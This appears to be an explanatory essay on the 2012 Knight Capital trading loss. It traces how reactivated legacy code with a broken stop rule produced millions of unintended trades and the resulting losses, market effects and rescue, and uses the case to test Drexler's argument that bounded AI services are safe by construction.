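# The 2012 Knight Capital trading loss and the safety of bounded automated systems

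## What happened at Knight Capital and why it bears on AI safety

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to American stock markets in about 45 minutes. The software had 212 small customer orders to fill, but it kept buying and selling after it had filled them because a faulty installation had reactivated disused code. The orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets. The software did one narrow job and apparently had no goal of its own, so the episode is a useful test of the idea in AI safety that such limited systems cannot do great harm.

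### Knight's business

Knight was chiefly a market maker, which the SEC's *Market Maker* (2000) defines as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a particular stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares therefore doesn't have to wait for a buyer. The market maker buys them at its quoted price and tries to resell them for slightly more. Knight did this mostly by computer and with its own money. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, lists about $1.4 billion of revenue for 2011, half of it from market making, and $187 million of profit before tax. The loss of 1 August 2012 was roughly two and a half times that profit.

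Many of the orders came from other brokers on behalf of their customers. The SEC found that in 2011 and 2012 Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about ten percent of all trading in US shares listed on an exchange. The software that failed, called SMARS, accounted for about one percent or more of all such trading by itself. SMARS already had the connections and speed to trade on an enormous scale for its ordinary work, so it could do damage on 1 August without being given any new power.

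### How an order router works

SMARS was an order router, which is software that receives an order to buy or sell shares and sends it, usually in pieces, to trading venues such as exchanges. The order the router receives is called the parent order, and the smaller orders it sends to fill the parent order are called child orders.

A buyer who asks for a very large number of shares all at once tends to push the price up before the purchase is complete. According to *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (Angel, Harris and Spatt, 2010), traders have always split large orders to limit this effect, and automation made it cheap to split them into even smaller ones. By the end of 2009, the average trade on the New York Stock Exchange was about 300 shares, half the average five years earlier. Even a small order may need splitting if no single venue has enough shares on offer at a good price.

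Suppose a router receives a parent order to buy 1,000 shares. It sends a child order for 300 shares to one exchange and another for 200 to a second. Both find sellers, and the exchanges report the trades back. The router now has 500 shares left to buy, so it sends more child orders until the shares bought add up to 1,000. The stop rule is the part of the software that matters most for what follows. It counts the shares already traded and stops the router from sending more child orders once the parent order is complete. Without a working stop rule, the router would buy its 1,000 shares and then keep buying.

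On 1 August, Knight's order router, SMARS, ran Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Each order carried a flag, a yes/no setting that tells the router which function to run. Knight had given Power Peg's old flag a new meaning, but one server still had the old code, so the flag switched Power Peg back on there. The stop rule in that code no longer worked, and each of the 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 trades on average.

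Some of those orders were to buy and others to sell. A firm's net position in a stock is what remains after its purchases and sales are offset. The firm is "long" if it ends up holding shares, and "short" if it has sold shares it did not own and must still obtain them. When the orders stopped, Knight was about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion short in 74 others. It had not intended to take these positions and had to make more trades to close them.

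### The size of the loss

Two figures for the loss circulate, $440 million and $460 million. The lower one comes from Knight Capital (2012), which announced the day after the event that it had exited the entire unwanted position at a pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. The figure rose as Knight finalized its accounts. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital (2012) reported $461.1 million of losses from the incident, including related costs. For the full year, it reported a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. Knight Capital's *Statement of Financial Condition*, the audited statement of its brokerage subsidiary, also gives the loss as $457.6 million.

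In its October 2013 settlement, the SEC gave a figure of "over $460 million" and attributed all of it to the unwanted positions, although the trading loss was $457.6 million. Perhaps its staff used the third-quarter number or rounded. The discrepancy is about half a percent and immaterial. More than $460 million is a better figure than Knight's $440 million, which was an estimate made within a day.

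The loss was a little under a third of the shareholders' equity that Knight had reported at the end of 2011. On paper the firm could absorb it, but the reaction nearly put Knight out of business. According to Knight Capital (2012), the loss led to a collapse of confidence among customers and trading partners and a "liquidity crisis", a shortage of ready money that would have threatened its ability to keep operating. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares. Knight combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

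### How far to trust the main source

Most of what people outside Knight know about the failure comes from the SEC's settlement order of 16 October 2013. The order is a legal document that sets out how Knight broke the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted this rule in 2010 to require brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule, with a penalty of $12 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

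The danger that the rule addressed was known in the industry, including at Knight. Knight had commissioned the 2010 paper by Angel and colleagues, who kept editorial control. They supported the rule while it was still a proposal, and warned that the market as a whole had no risk controls that could deal with a "computer-generated meltdown" in real time.

Knight's consent is weak evidence that every finding is correct, since a firm that wants a case closed may let a doubtful detail stand. Within days, the software engineer John Allspaw raised a different objection in a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*. He argued that nobody should read the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident, because the SEC compared what Knight did with what the rule required. It did not try to find out why the choices of Knight's engineers had made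 sense to them at the time, what trade-offs they faced, or what they did well once things went wrong. He pointed out that electronic trading has no separate body to investigate accidents, as aviation does.

Allspaw is right that the SEC's order explains little about the people involved, such as why a technician missed a server or why nobody reacted to a warning. Its remarks on what would have prevented the loss also benefit from hindsight. The order is much stronger on what the software did, because a sequence of code changes and a count of trades depend little on anyone's motives. Its outline also matches what Knight told its shareholders, that an installation of trading software had led to a large number of erroneous orders. The finer technical details, including the broken stop rule, come largely from the SEC's account.

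The SEC's press release refers to more than 4 million *orders*, but in the settlement order the SEC counted 4 million *executions*, meaning completed trades, and put the number of orders only at "millions". The settlement order is the more careful text, and the two counts may differ because one order can lead to several trades or to none.

### Bounded services

The loss is relevant to AI safety because of a proposal by K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Much of the worry about advanced AI had centred on a single, very capable system that pursues its own goals across the whole world. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers could get the same range of abilities from many separate services, each performing particular tasks, and that one of these services could be the development of new ones. In a talk of the same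 title a year earlier, he had described such services as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources" (Drexler, 2018). Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, he judged that its model fitted the AI of that day quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

A bounded service is a system that performs a set task with limited resources in limited time. Drexler's favourite example is machine translation, where the system takes in text, produces a version in another language, and is finished. It may need detailed knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, but it doesn't plan to influence what chemists do.

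A service contrasts with an agent, which Drexler defines only loosely, as a system that is "best thought of as directed toward goals" and that plans and interacts with the world. A slightly tighter definition helps with a borderline case like an order router. An agent is a system that engages in goal pursuit, which means choosing actions because of their expected effect on some outcome and changing them when that effect changes. A chess program does this when it picks a move because it improves its chances of winning, and picks a different one when the position makes the first a blunder, whereas a cash register adds up prices in the same way whatever follows from the total. On either definition some services are also agents, and Drexler counts self-driving cars among them.

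Goals matter to the safety argument because an agent with an open-ended goal may benefit from gathering resources or keeping itself running, whatever the goal is. Drexler argues that a system built for bounded tasks need not have goals of that kind, however intelligent it is. Such a system would lack one dangerous motive, but it could still do damage in other ways. Drexler's argument therefore does not show that a system with a narrow task and no goals is safe by construction, meaning that its design alone prevents great harm, without checks added from outside. That conclusion is tempting, but Drexler does not draw it, and his report has a whole section on the "ample risks" of AI services.

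SMARS seems to fall into the gap. Its task was extremely narrow, and each parent order specified the quantity at which it should stop. Whether SMARS actually falls into the gap depends on two questions.

It is not obvious that SMARS lacked a goal. A router adjusts what it sends as reports of trades come back, so it could be described as pursuing the completion of the parent order. If that description is fair, the Knight case is an example of an agent going wrong, and we can learn little from it about systems without goals.

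If SMARS did lack a goal, its failure could be read as showing that a narrow task protects nobody. A defender of bounded services can reply by distinguishing two kinds of bound. A stated bound is a limit that the design intends, like a notice in a lift that reads "maximum eight persons". An enforced bound is a limit that a separate mechanism imposes whatever the rest of the system does, like a sensor that keeps an overloaded lift from moving. The defender can say that SMARS had only stated bounds, and that a router with enforced bounds would have stopped early, with a small loss. That may well be true, but an enforced bound is an outside check, so any safety it provides does not come from the kind of system SMARS was.

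## How disused code came back into operation

Power Peg's stop rule worked for as long as Knight used the function. Knight accidentally broke the rule in 2005, two years after retiring Power Peg, and apparently nobody realised until 1 August 2012. By then, a series of fairly ordinary software decisions had made it possible for a customer's order to reach the broken code. The SEC's settlement order describes this history.

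### From 2003 to July 2012

In 2003, Knight left the Power Peg code on its production servers, which handled real orders. The code was still "callable", meaning that an order with the right flag would run it. Firms often leave old code in place because deleting it takes work and may break something that depends on it. On Kitchen Soap, Allspaw asked readers whether they could list every active and inactive path through their own software, evidently expecting that none could.

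According to the SEC, in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted traded shares, on which the stop rule depended, to an earlier point in the SMARS code. It did so partly because it wanted to use the function in another application. Allspaw objected that the SEC gave no reason for the move, and that engineers don't do such work without one, but this reason appears in a later paragraph of the SEC's order. In moving the function, Knight "inadvertently disabled" the count in Power Peg, and it did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

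The SEC did not explain how moving a piece of code to an earlier point could disable it. A count of traded shares is only useful if the software updates it after every trade. Perhaps Knight moved the updating step out of the repeating part of Power Peg, so Power Peg kept sending orders while the count stayed the same. That is a guess, but it fits what the server did in 2012.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered individual investors slightly better prices, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved the programme as a 12-month pilot on 3 July, only four weeks before the launch. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers' orders could take part. To mark those orders, it reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code in the same update, after which the flag would have activated only the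 new function.

A flag's effect depends on the software that reads it. While some servers had the new code and others had the old, the same order could trigger either of two functions, depending on which server received it.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, a sensible precaution because a faulty update then affects only part of the system while engineers watch it. But one of Knight's technicians did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, so that server kept Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody checked it. The eighth server probably showed no sign of trouble for the next few days, because the retail programme had not begun and there was no reason to set the flag on orders.

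Orders for the programme arrived on 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The 212 orders that caused the loss had come in before the market opened. Knight meant to send them to the opening auction, in which an exchange sets a stock's first price of the day. Automated e-mails had already mentioned Power Peg that morning, but Knight's staff did not act on them.

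### The loop with and without its stop rule

The SEC described the logic of Power Peg in words. In simplified form, the version that Knight used until 2003 amounted to this:

```
filled = 0
while filled < size of parent order:
    send a child order
    when it trades, add the shares traded to filled
stop
```

The word "while" makes the computer repeat the indented lines for as long as the condition after it is true. Each trade raises the count, called `filled`. Once the count reaches the size of the parent order, the condition is false and the router stops. The version that ran on 1 August amounted to this:

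```
filled = 0
while filled < size of parent order:
    send a child order
stop
```

The line that updates the count is missing, so the count stays at zero. Zero is always less than the size of the order, so the computer never reaches the last line. It is unclear whether the real code still made this comparison or whether Knight had moved it away too, but the result is the same either way.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares, and the router splits the order into five child orders of 100 shares each. Sellers fill each child order immediately.

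| Child order | Shares bought so far | Count as designed | Count as it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 500, so the router stops | 0, so the router continues |
| 6 | 600 | (no sixth order) | 0 |
| 7 | 700 | (no seventh order) | 0 |

The customer has all 500 shares after the fifth trade. Knight unintentionally buys every share after that for itself. The loop doesn't stop on its own, so the total depends only on how quickly the market fills the child orders and how long someone takes to shut the router down.

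The SEC called the 212 real parent orders small but did not publish their sizes. Knight traded 397 million shares, or about 1.9 million for each parent order. If every parent order had been for 500 shares, Knight should have traded 106,000 shares in all, and it traded about 3,700 times as many. The average trade was for roughly 100 shares, so the lots in the example are realistic.

Four million trades in 45 minutes average about 1,500 a second, or seven a second for each parent order. The real pace was probably uneven, because Knight's engineers spread the fault to the other seven servers when they tried to undo the update. The error was in the total, which Power Peg had stopped tracking, so a single child order for 100 shares would not have looked unusual in size.

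Another part of Knight's order-handling system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Power Peg presumably did not need such a message while it kept its own count. After 2005, only that message could have signaled Power Peg to stop, and Knight had not built a connection to carry it. The fact that SMARS kept sending orders also bears on whether it was pursuing the completion of the parent orders.

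### Why nobody found the fault earlier

No step between 2003 and 2012 would have caused the runaway orders on its own. Leaving Power Peg on the servers did no harm while no order carried its flag, and its broken stop rule made no difference while nobody ran it. Reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had removed the old code from every server. If Knight had chosen a new flag for the retail programme, the missed server would probably have mattered little, because its old software would have had no function attached to that flag. Some customers might have missed out on a better price.

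The stop rule was the last protection. If Knight had left it intact in 2005 and made all the other mistakes, the eighth server would still have run the wrong function, but it would have stopped each order at the right number of shares. Knight would have had at most 212 mishandled orders to sort out.

Allspaw quotes Nancy Leveson, a researcher in system safety, who told the SEC in October 2012 that many accidents come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as expected. That describes much of the Knight case. The new code worked, and the flag reached the servers as intended, but Power Peg had been defective for seven years. A small test order in 2005 would probably have shown it buying too much, and the SEC similarly wrote that a retest could have revealed the fault. Knight had no plan to use the function again, so the need for a retest was less obvious then than it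 is in hindsight.

Even thorough testing of the new code could not have revealed the fault. Engineers test the version they intend to release, and in that version the flag started the retail function. The broken loop was in the version Knight was replacing. *Knightmare* (2014), a popular retelling, describes the new code as "thoroughly tested" but gives no source for this in its account of the installation, and the SEC did not mention any tests of it. The claim may well be true, since seven servers processed the retail orders correctly.

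A test on the live servers would have revealed the problem only if it had included the eighth server, which lacked the new software. A single test order sent to a random server would have had a seven-in-eight chance of going through without trouble. The computer systems engineer Badizadegan (2023) reports in *The Knight Capital Disaster* that Knight tested retail orders on one live server before the launch. That server had the new software, and the test succeeded.

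Comparing the software on all eight servers would have exposed the problem. The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" could have identified the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. Allspaw doubts that reviews guarantee safety, and he cites Leveson's experience of the Space Shuttle, whose software still had worrying gaps although NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain it. This example doesn't seem very apt, because checking whether eight computers hold the same files is much easier than finding every flaw in a complex program. Allspaw is right that a written procedure would not have guaranteed that someone did the check properly, but it would still have given Knight a good chance of catching this mistake with very little effort.

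### What later accounts add

Some secondary accounts follow the SEC's findings closely. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, for instance, gives the paragraph number for each step. Many others include details that the SEC never reported, and even Knight's own early description was imprecise. In a filing of 9 August 2012, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight linked the problem to software it had installed "that day", but the SEC later found that the installation had begun on 27 July.

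Many retellings add a faulty deployment script, a small program that copies new software to each server in turn. In the fullest version, Badizadegan writes that one server was down for maintenance and refused the connection, but the script continued with the others and reported success. The server then came back with its old software. In this account, the technician relied on the script's false report rather than simply forgetting a server.

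Badizadegan says he is telling the story second- or third-hand, partly from people who worked at Knight. Scripts were already under suspicion before his account. Nine days after the SEC published its order, SiliconANGLE's *How poor DevOps culture led to a $465M trading loss* (2013) blamed "most likely horrible deployment scripts", which was plainly conjecture. Badizadegan's sources may have known the conjecture was correct, or they may have picked it up from articles like this one.

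The SEC's finding that a technician "did not copy" the code is compatible with a faulty script. Some of Badizadegan's other details are harder to reconcile with the order. He describes ten servers and a single run of the script on 27 July, while the SEC describes eight servers and an installation over successive days. He also puts the unwanted positions at $7.65 billion, although the SEC's figures for the long and short positions add up to $6.65 billion. The script is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Readers can easily mistake it for an official finding because some retellings, such as the blogger Vivian Voss's, combine the SEC's account of the eight servers with a script that reported success. Whether there was a script matters mainly for how much blame the technician deserves, since nobody checked the result in either case.

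Another common claim is that Power Peg was a test program, built to buy at high prices and sell at low ones so that Knight could test its other software. This is probably wrong and seems to go back to a theory from the week of the accident. On 2 August, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) could report only Knight's explanation that newly installed trading software had caused the trouble. The market-data firm Nanex tried to work out the rest from the pattern of trades. According to the International Business Times, it saw pairs of trades in shares of the energy company Exelon that each lost about 15 cents, at a rate of 40 a second.

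Nanex suggested that Knight had released its testing software into the live market by accident. It presented this as a theory, and the text that TraderPlanet republished begins "We believe". By 7 August the theory was circulating on blogs, including in *Accidental Deployment* (2012). Nanex did not have the SEC's findings, which came out more than a year later. In Nanex's account, the "Tester" was a program that Knight had added to the release by mistake, whereas the SEC found an old function that Knight had failed to remove. Later writers seem to have combined the two accounts, calling Nanex's tester Power Peg.

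The trades also fit the SEC's account better. A program that bought and sold in equal pairs would have ended the morning with almost no net position, but Knight was left with billions of dollars of shares that it had bought or owed. The quick succession of purchases and sales in Exelon could have come from two runaway loops, one started by a customer's buy order and the other by another customer's sell order. The 212 parent orders led to trades in only 154 stocks, so some stocks must have had more than one order.

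Bloomberg News published a more accurate account in the same month. Two people briefed on the matter told its reporters that installing a new program had reactivated old software. They also said that this software multiplied trades by one thousand, a detail that is not in the SEC's order. A loop without a stop rule has no fixed multiplier, so the figure may have been a rough description of the scale.

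If Power Peg was not a test program, its purpose is less certain. The SEC did not say what it was for. Badizadegan describes it as a tool that let manual market makers keep an order standing at a fixed price, with SMARS renewing the order each time it traded. This is the only explanation with a traceable source, and it would explain why the code sent the same order again and again.

Badizadegan writes that Power Peg cancelled an order when the count reached "a certain (very large)" number. If that number was the same for every order, even a working stop rule would have let a 500-share order keep trading far beyond 500 shares. The SEC, however, stated that the count stopped the router once the parent order was full. The two descriptions could both be right if market makers entered very large parent orders. If they conflict, the SEC's deserves more trust, since its staff investigated the firm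 and Badizadegan relied partly on other people's recollections.

He also gives reasons for two choices that the SEC did not explain. He says Knight reused the old flag because the message format had no room for a new one. According to him, the automated tests for Power Peg began to fail during the 2005 changes because the code that reported its positions to other systems had broken. He says Knight then deleted the tests because nobody used the function any more. If he is right, Knight had a sign in 2005 that its changes had damaged Power Peg, though it had little reason then to think the damage would ever matter.

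## How unintended orders became a loss of $460 million

Knight lost money because its own orders moved prices against it, and it then had to trade many of the same shares again to get rid of them. Buying shares by accident does not in itself lose money, because the buyer can resell them. The 212 customer orders cost Knight an average of about $2.2 million each.

### The parts of the loss

A stock has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. Market makers normally earn the gap between them, called the spread. A trader in a hurry pays the spread by buying at the ask and selling at the bid, as Knight apparently did on 1 August. According to a post on the investors' forum Mutual Fund Observer, Nanex attributed the losses on pairs of trades in Exelon, about 15 cents each, to buying at the ask and selling at the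 bid.

The second cost comes from moving the price. Sellers offer a limited number of shares at the best price, and once a buyer has taken those, the next shares cost more. Splitting an order into smaller pieces doesn't prevent this if the router never stops sending them.

The third cost comes from closing the positions, because selling a large holding quickly pushes the price down, much as buying it pushed the price up.

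Suppose a stock trades at around $20, with a bid of $19.99 and an ask of $20.01. A runaway router buys 100,000 shares and immediately sells 20,000 of them, leaving the firm with 80,000. If every 1,000 shares of that position push the price up by one cent, the price reaches $20.80 and the firm has paid about $20.40 per share on average. It then quickly sells all 80,000 for an average of $19.90.

| Part of the loss | Shares | Loss per share | Total |
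|---|---|---|---|
| Spread on shares bought and sold again | 20,000 | $0.02 | $400 |
| Overpayment on the remaining shares | 80,000 | $0.40 | $32,000 |
| Selling the remaining shares below $20 | 80,000 | $0.10 | $8,000 |
| Whole loss | | | $40,400 |

A short position loses money in the same way, with the directions reversed. The firm sells at prices that its own selling has lowered, and later pays more to buy the shares back. In the New York Times, Popper described only the losses on long positions, where Knight had to sell overvalued shares at a lower price. That covers about half of what happened, since Knight's short positions were nearly as large as its long ones ($3.15 billion against $3.5 billion).

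The SEC did not break down the loss, but its figures allow a rough upper estimate of how much Knight lost to the spread. Knight traded 397 million shares, which could make at most about 198 million pairs of one share bought and one sold. At 15 cents a pair, as in Exelon, Knight would have lost $30 million. The average spread would have had to be about $2.30 to account for the whole loss. Spreads in some thinly traded stocks may well have been wider than in Exelon, but these paired trades, which Nanex had in mind when it described the system as "very efficient at burning money", probably account for only a small part of the total. Most of the loss must have come from the shares that Knight was left holding or owing.

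### How fast the loss grew

The table below shows the totals as average rates over 45 minutes. It adds the long and short positions together because Knight had to close both.

| | Total | Per minute | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted position | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10 million | $170,000 |

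At the average rate, the position passed the $2 million limit that Knight had set for the account holding it in about a second.

These averages are useful for scale, but they are a poor guide to any particular minute. Trading seems to have been heavy from the start. Pisani reported in *The Knight Fiasco* (2012) that shortly after 10:00, half an hour into the session, about 300 million shares had changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange, well over twice the normal number. This suggests that most of Knight's volume came before 10:00, though two-thirds of it would have come by then even at a steady pace. Pisani's figure also includes other firms' trades and leaves out other exchanges. It can't show whether Knight's pace peaked in the first few minutes or later, when its engineers accidentally spread the fault to the other servers.

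The loss also built up unevenly, rather than at a steady $10 million a minute. Part of it arose only when Knight got out of the position, and later purchases cost more than early ones because the price had already risen. In the example above, buying 80,000 shares led to an overpayment of $32,000. If someone had stopped the router after 40,000 shares, the price would have risen by only 40 cents and the average overpayment would have been 20 cents a share, or $8,000 in all, a quarter as much.

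If each share bought raises the price by a fixed amount *k*, then buying *N* shares costs about ½*kN*² more than it would have at the starting price. Real markets are less regular, since a higher price tends to attract new sellers. Still, the second half of those 45 minutes could easily have cost more than the first, even at the same pace of trading.

### How far prices moved

The SEC reported that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than five percent. In 37 of those 75, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than ten percent. The most extreme cases seem to have been small companies. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from the previous day's close of $3.50 to $14.76, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

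*Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021), published in the Journal of Financial Economics, uses market data from the Knight accident as something like a natural experiment. When a share price rises during heavy buying, it is usually hard to tell whether the buying raised the price or good news about the company caused both. Knight's unintended orders resulted from a missed software update, which had nothing to do with the prospects of the companies whose shares it traded.

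They looked at two kinds of cost. The first was standard measures of liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily investors can trade a stock, such as the spread and the number of shares on offer. The second was what large institutions, such as pension funds, paid to trade. One measure of this is the implementation shortfall, the difference between the price when an investor decides to trade and the price it gets. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2018, they wrote that these figures came from a proprietary data set.

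Stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about 4%, and those in which it built large short positions fell by about as much. All of them became much harder to trade. Prices and spreads took one day to return to normal, but institutions' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week, so spreads alone understated how long the disruption lasted.

The typical price move of 4% gives a rough idea of how much Knight overpaid. If Knight traded evenly as prices moved, its average price was about 2% worse than normal, which comes to $133 million on $6.65 billion. If it did nearly all its trading at the most extreme prices, the figure doubles to $266 million. Both estimates leave a large part of the $457.6 million trading loss unexplained. Some of the remainder was probably the cost of closing the positions quickly. The rest may be because Knight had more money in stocks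 that moved by more than 4%.

The paper's title refers to slow-moving capital, the idea that investors who could profit by taking the other side of unusual trades need time to arrive. This could explain why institutions' costs stayed high for so long. An investor who takes the other side of a small trade only has to hold a few hundred shares for a moment, but taking the other side of a pension fund's trade requires the money and willingness to hold a large position for longer.

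Knight's own troubles could be another reason, because a weakened market maker is less able to make markets. The 2018 version offers some support for this. It reported that stocks for which Knight was the designated market maker became harder to trade in the two days before another market maker took them over, even where the faulty orders had barely affected them. The abstract of the published version omits this result, so it deserves less weight.

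The disruption also affected options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Spreads on options linked to the affected stocks widened by as much as a third, according to *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019). The overall market moved little, with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, closing down about 0.3 percent, according to the Arab News report *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*.

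### Why most of the trades stood

An exchange can cancel a trade if the price is clearly a mistake. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. The radio station KALW (2012) listed the six stocks as Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. Even in those six, the exchange cancelled only trades priced at least 30 percent above or below the opening price, according to Arab News.

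Knight's orders were all mistakes, but few of the resulting prices reached the threshold. Prices typically moved by about 4%, far below it.

The exchange had little freedom to cancel more trades. In May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. That September, the SEC approved rules that set clearer standards for cancelling trades and reduced the exchanges' discretion. At the time of the accident, the rules were still a pilot scheme, which had been due to expire the day before, on 31 July 2012. A notice in the Federal Register (2012) shows that NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, proposed to extend them until February 2013. *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012), by the law firm CMS, quotes SEC chair Mary Schapiro as saying after the accident that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the marketplace certainty.

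Letting the trades stand left the loss with Knight, which had caused it. This seems fairer than cancelling them all, and it also gives other firms a reason to check their software. A commentator quoted on Mutual Fund Observer complained that the exchange's decision might have thrown Knight "under the bus". Cancelling all the trades would have saved Knight, but it could have harmed investors who had no part in the mistake. For example, if an investor had sold shares to Knight at $20.80 and used the money to buy other shares, cancelling the sale an hour later would have returned the old shares but left the investor without the money to pay for the new ones.

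### Getting out of the position

Knight Capital said little about how it closed the position. In its annual report, it wrote only that its brokerage subsidiary had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position". The subsidiary had finished by the following day.

Knight's position was largely balanced against moves in the whole stock market. If the market had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost about $35 million on the shares it held and gained about $31.5 million on the shares it owed. But this balance did not protect Knight from the main risk, which was that the prices it had moved would return to normal. Knight had pushed up the prices of the stocks it held and pushed down the prices of the stocks it owed, so it would lose money on both.

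Waiting for prices to settle would therefore not have recovered the overpayment. It might have saved some of the cost of trading in a hurry, but it would have been very risky. The position was more than four times Knight's shareholders' equity. If the shares it had bought had fallen another 5% and those it had sold short had risen another 5%, Knight would have lost about $330 million more. It also needed to obtain shares for delivery, because it had sold some short without first arranging to borrow them, which the SEC later found to be a separate breach of its rules.

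US brokers must also keep a minimum amount of net capital, which is roughly what remains of their own money after deductions for assets that are risky or hard to sell. The SEC wrote that Knight had "significant net capital problems". In its August 2012 quarterly report, Knight Capital Group said that its brokerage subsidiaries had met the requirements at all times. Both statements may be true, since a firm can come close to a limit without breaching it.

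### The rescue and the merger

By the evening of 2 August, Knight had got rid of the shares but was close to collapse. Its own share price had fallen by 32 percent on Wednesday and by another 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58. Rexrode reported in *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012) that at least two financial institutions had stopped trading with it. A market maker can do little business if other firms refuse to trade with it. In the quarterly report, Knight acknowledged "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

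The investors who put in $400 million on 6 August included the broker TD Ameritrade, the investment firm Blackstone and GETCO, Knight's later merger partner, according to Euromoney's *Hotspot's August FX volumes plunge on Knight's near death experience*. Their preferred stock was convertible into about 73% of Knight's ordinary shares, which would leave existing shareholders with about 27% of the company. The conversion price works out at $1.50 a share, 42% below the previous Thursday's closing price.

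Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said in Knight Capital Group's (2012) announcement that the new money restored the firm's capital to a level that "more than offsets the loss". Knight could set the loss against tax, and Joyce put the after-tax loss at $270 million, according to ABI's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*. On that basis he was right, because the new money came to $400 million, or $359.5 million after fees and other costs. It did not cover the pre-tax loss of $440 million.

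Customers came back fairly quickly. Trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell by 44% in August, and Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) suggested that the firm's reputation would take longer to repair than its finances. But Knight Capital later reported that volumes in its electronic trading services were mostly back to their earlier level by the end of September.

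Knight agreed to merge with GETCO on 19 December 2012, less than five months after the accident. The price was $1.4 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*, or roughly $3.70 a share, counting the preferred stock that investors had not yet converted. The rescuers had paid $1.50 a share, so they more than doubled their money in less than a year. Shareholders who had owned Knight since before the accident, when the price was a little over $10, were still down by more than 60 percent.

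### Who bore the harm

Most of the $460 million went to other traders. When Knight paid 40 cents too much for a share, the seller received 40 cents more than usual. The firms that later took over Knight's position at a good price gained in the same way. The money came from Knight's shareholders and partly from the US Treasury, which collected less tax from Knight but presumably recovered some of it from the firms that gained.

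The SEC noted that the price movements also affected other market participants, giving some worse prices than they would otherwise have received and others better ones. Someone who bought Wizzard shares that morning may have paid several times their normal price, unless the exchange cancelled the trade. Knight said that the erroneous orders had not harmed its own clients, although it had to send some clients to rival firms to complete their orders.

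In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) also recorded a "deemed dividend" of $373.4 million from the rescue, an accounting estimate of how far below market value the new investors had bought their shares. No cash left the company, but the old shareholders in effect gave up that much to keep it in business.

Real economic cost is what remains after these gains and losses cancel out. It includes the time of lawyers, bankers and engineers who could have been doing something else, and any worthwhile trades that investors gave up because trading had become too expensive. Legal and professional costs related to the accident came to about $10.5 million in 2012, and the fees and costs of the rescue to another $40.5 million, though some of that was probably profit for the advisers rather than the cost of their work. Nobody seems to have totaled the higher trading costs that institutions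 faced for more than a week. Those costs were also partly a transfer, from investors such as pension funds to whoever traded with them. The real cost was therefore probably well below $460 million, but it is hard to be more precise.

Knight's existing shareholders owned about 99 million shares, which lost roughly $750 million of their market value in two days. That was far more than the trading loss, because investors also feared that the business would not survive. The event nearly destroyed the firm and led to the end of its independence within a year. Its staff fared better at first. Knight had 1,524 full-time employees at the end of 2012, about a hundred more than a year earlier, mainly because it had bought another business and expanded some of its own.

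## Why limits and staff did not stop the router, and what has changed since

Knight had several safeguards against mistaken orders, but none could automatically stop its router, SMARS, once it was sending too many. Some checked orders before they reached the router, so they could not catch errors the router introduced. Others only produced information that someone had to read and act on while the unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second.

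### The safeguards at Knight

Three of Knight's systems handled customers' orders before SMARS did, and the SEC found that all three had controls against mistaken orders. The 212 parent orders were small and valid, so they passed these controls. The fault came later, when SMARS turned parent orders into child orders. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it.

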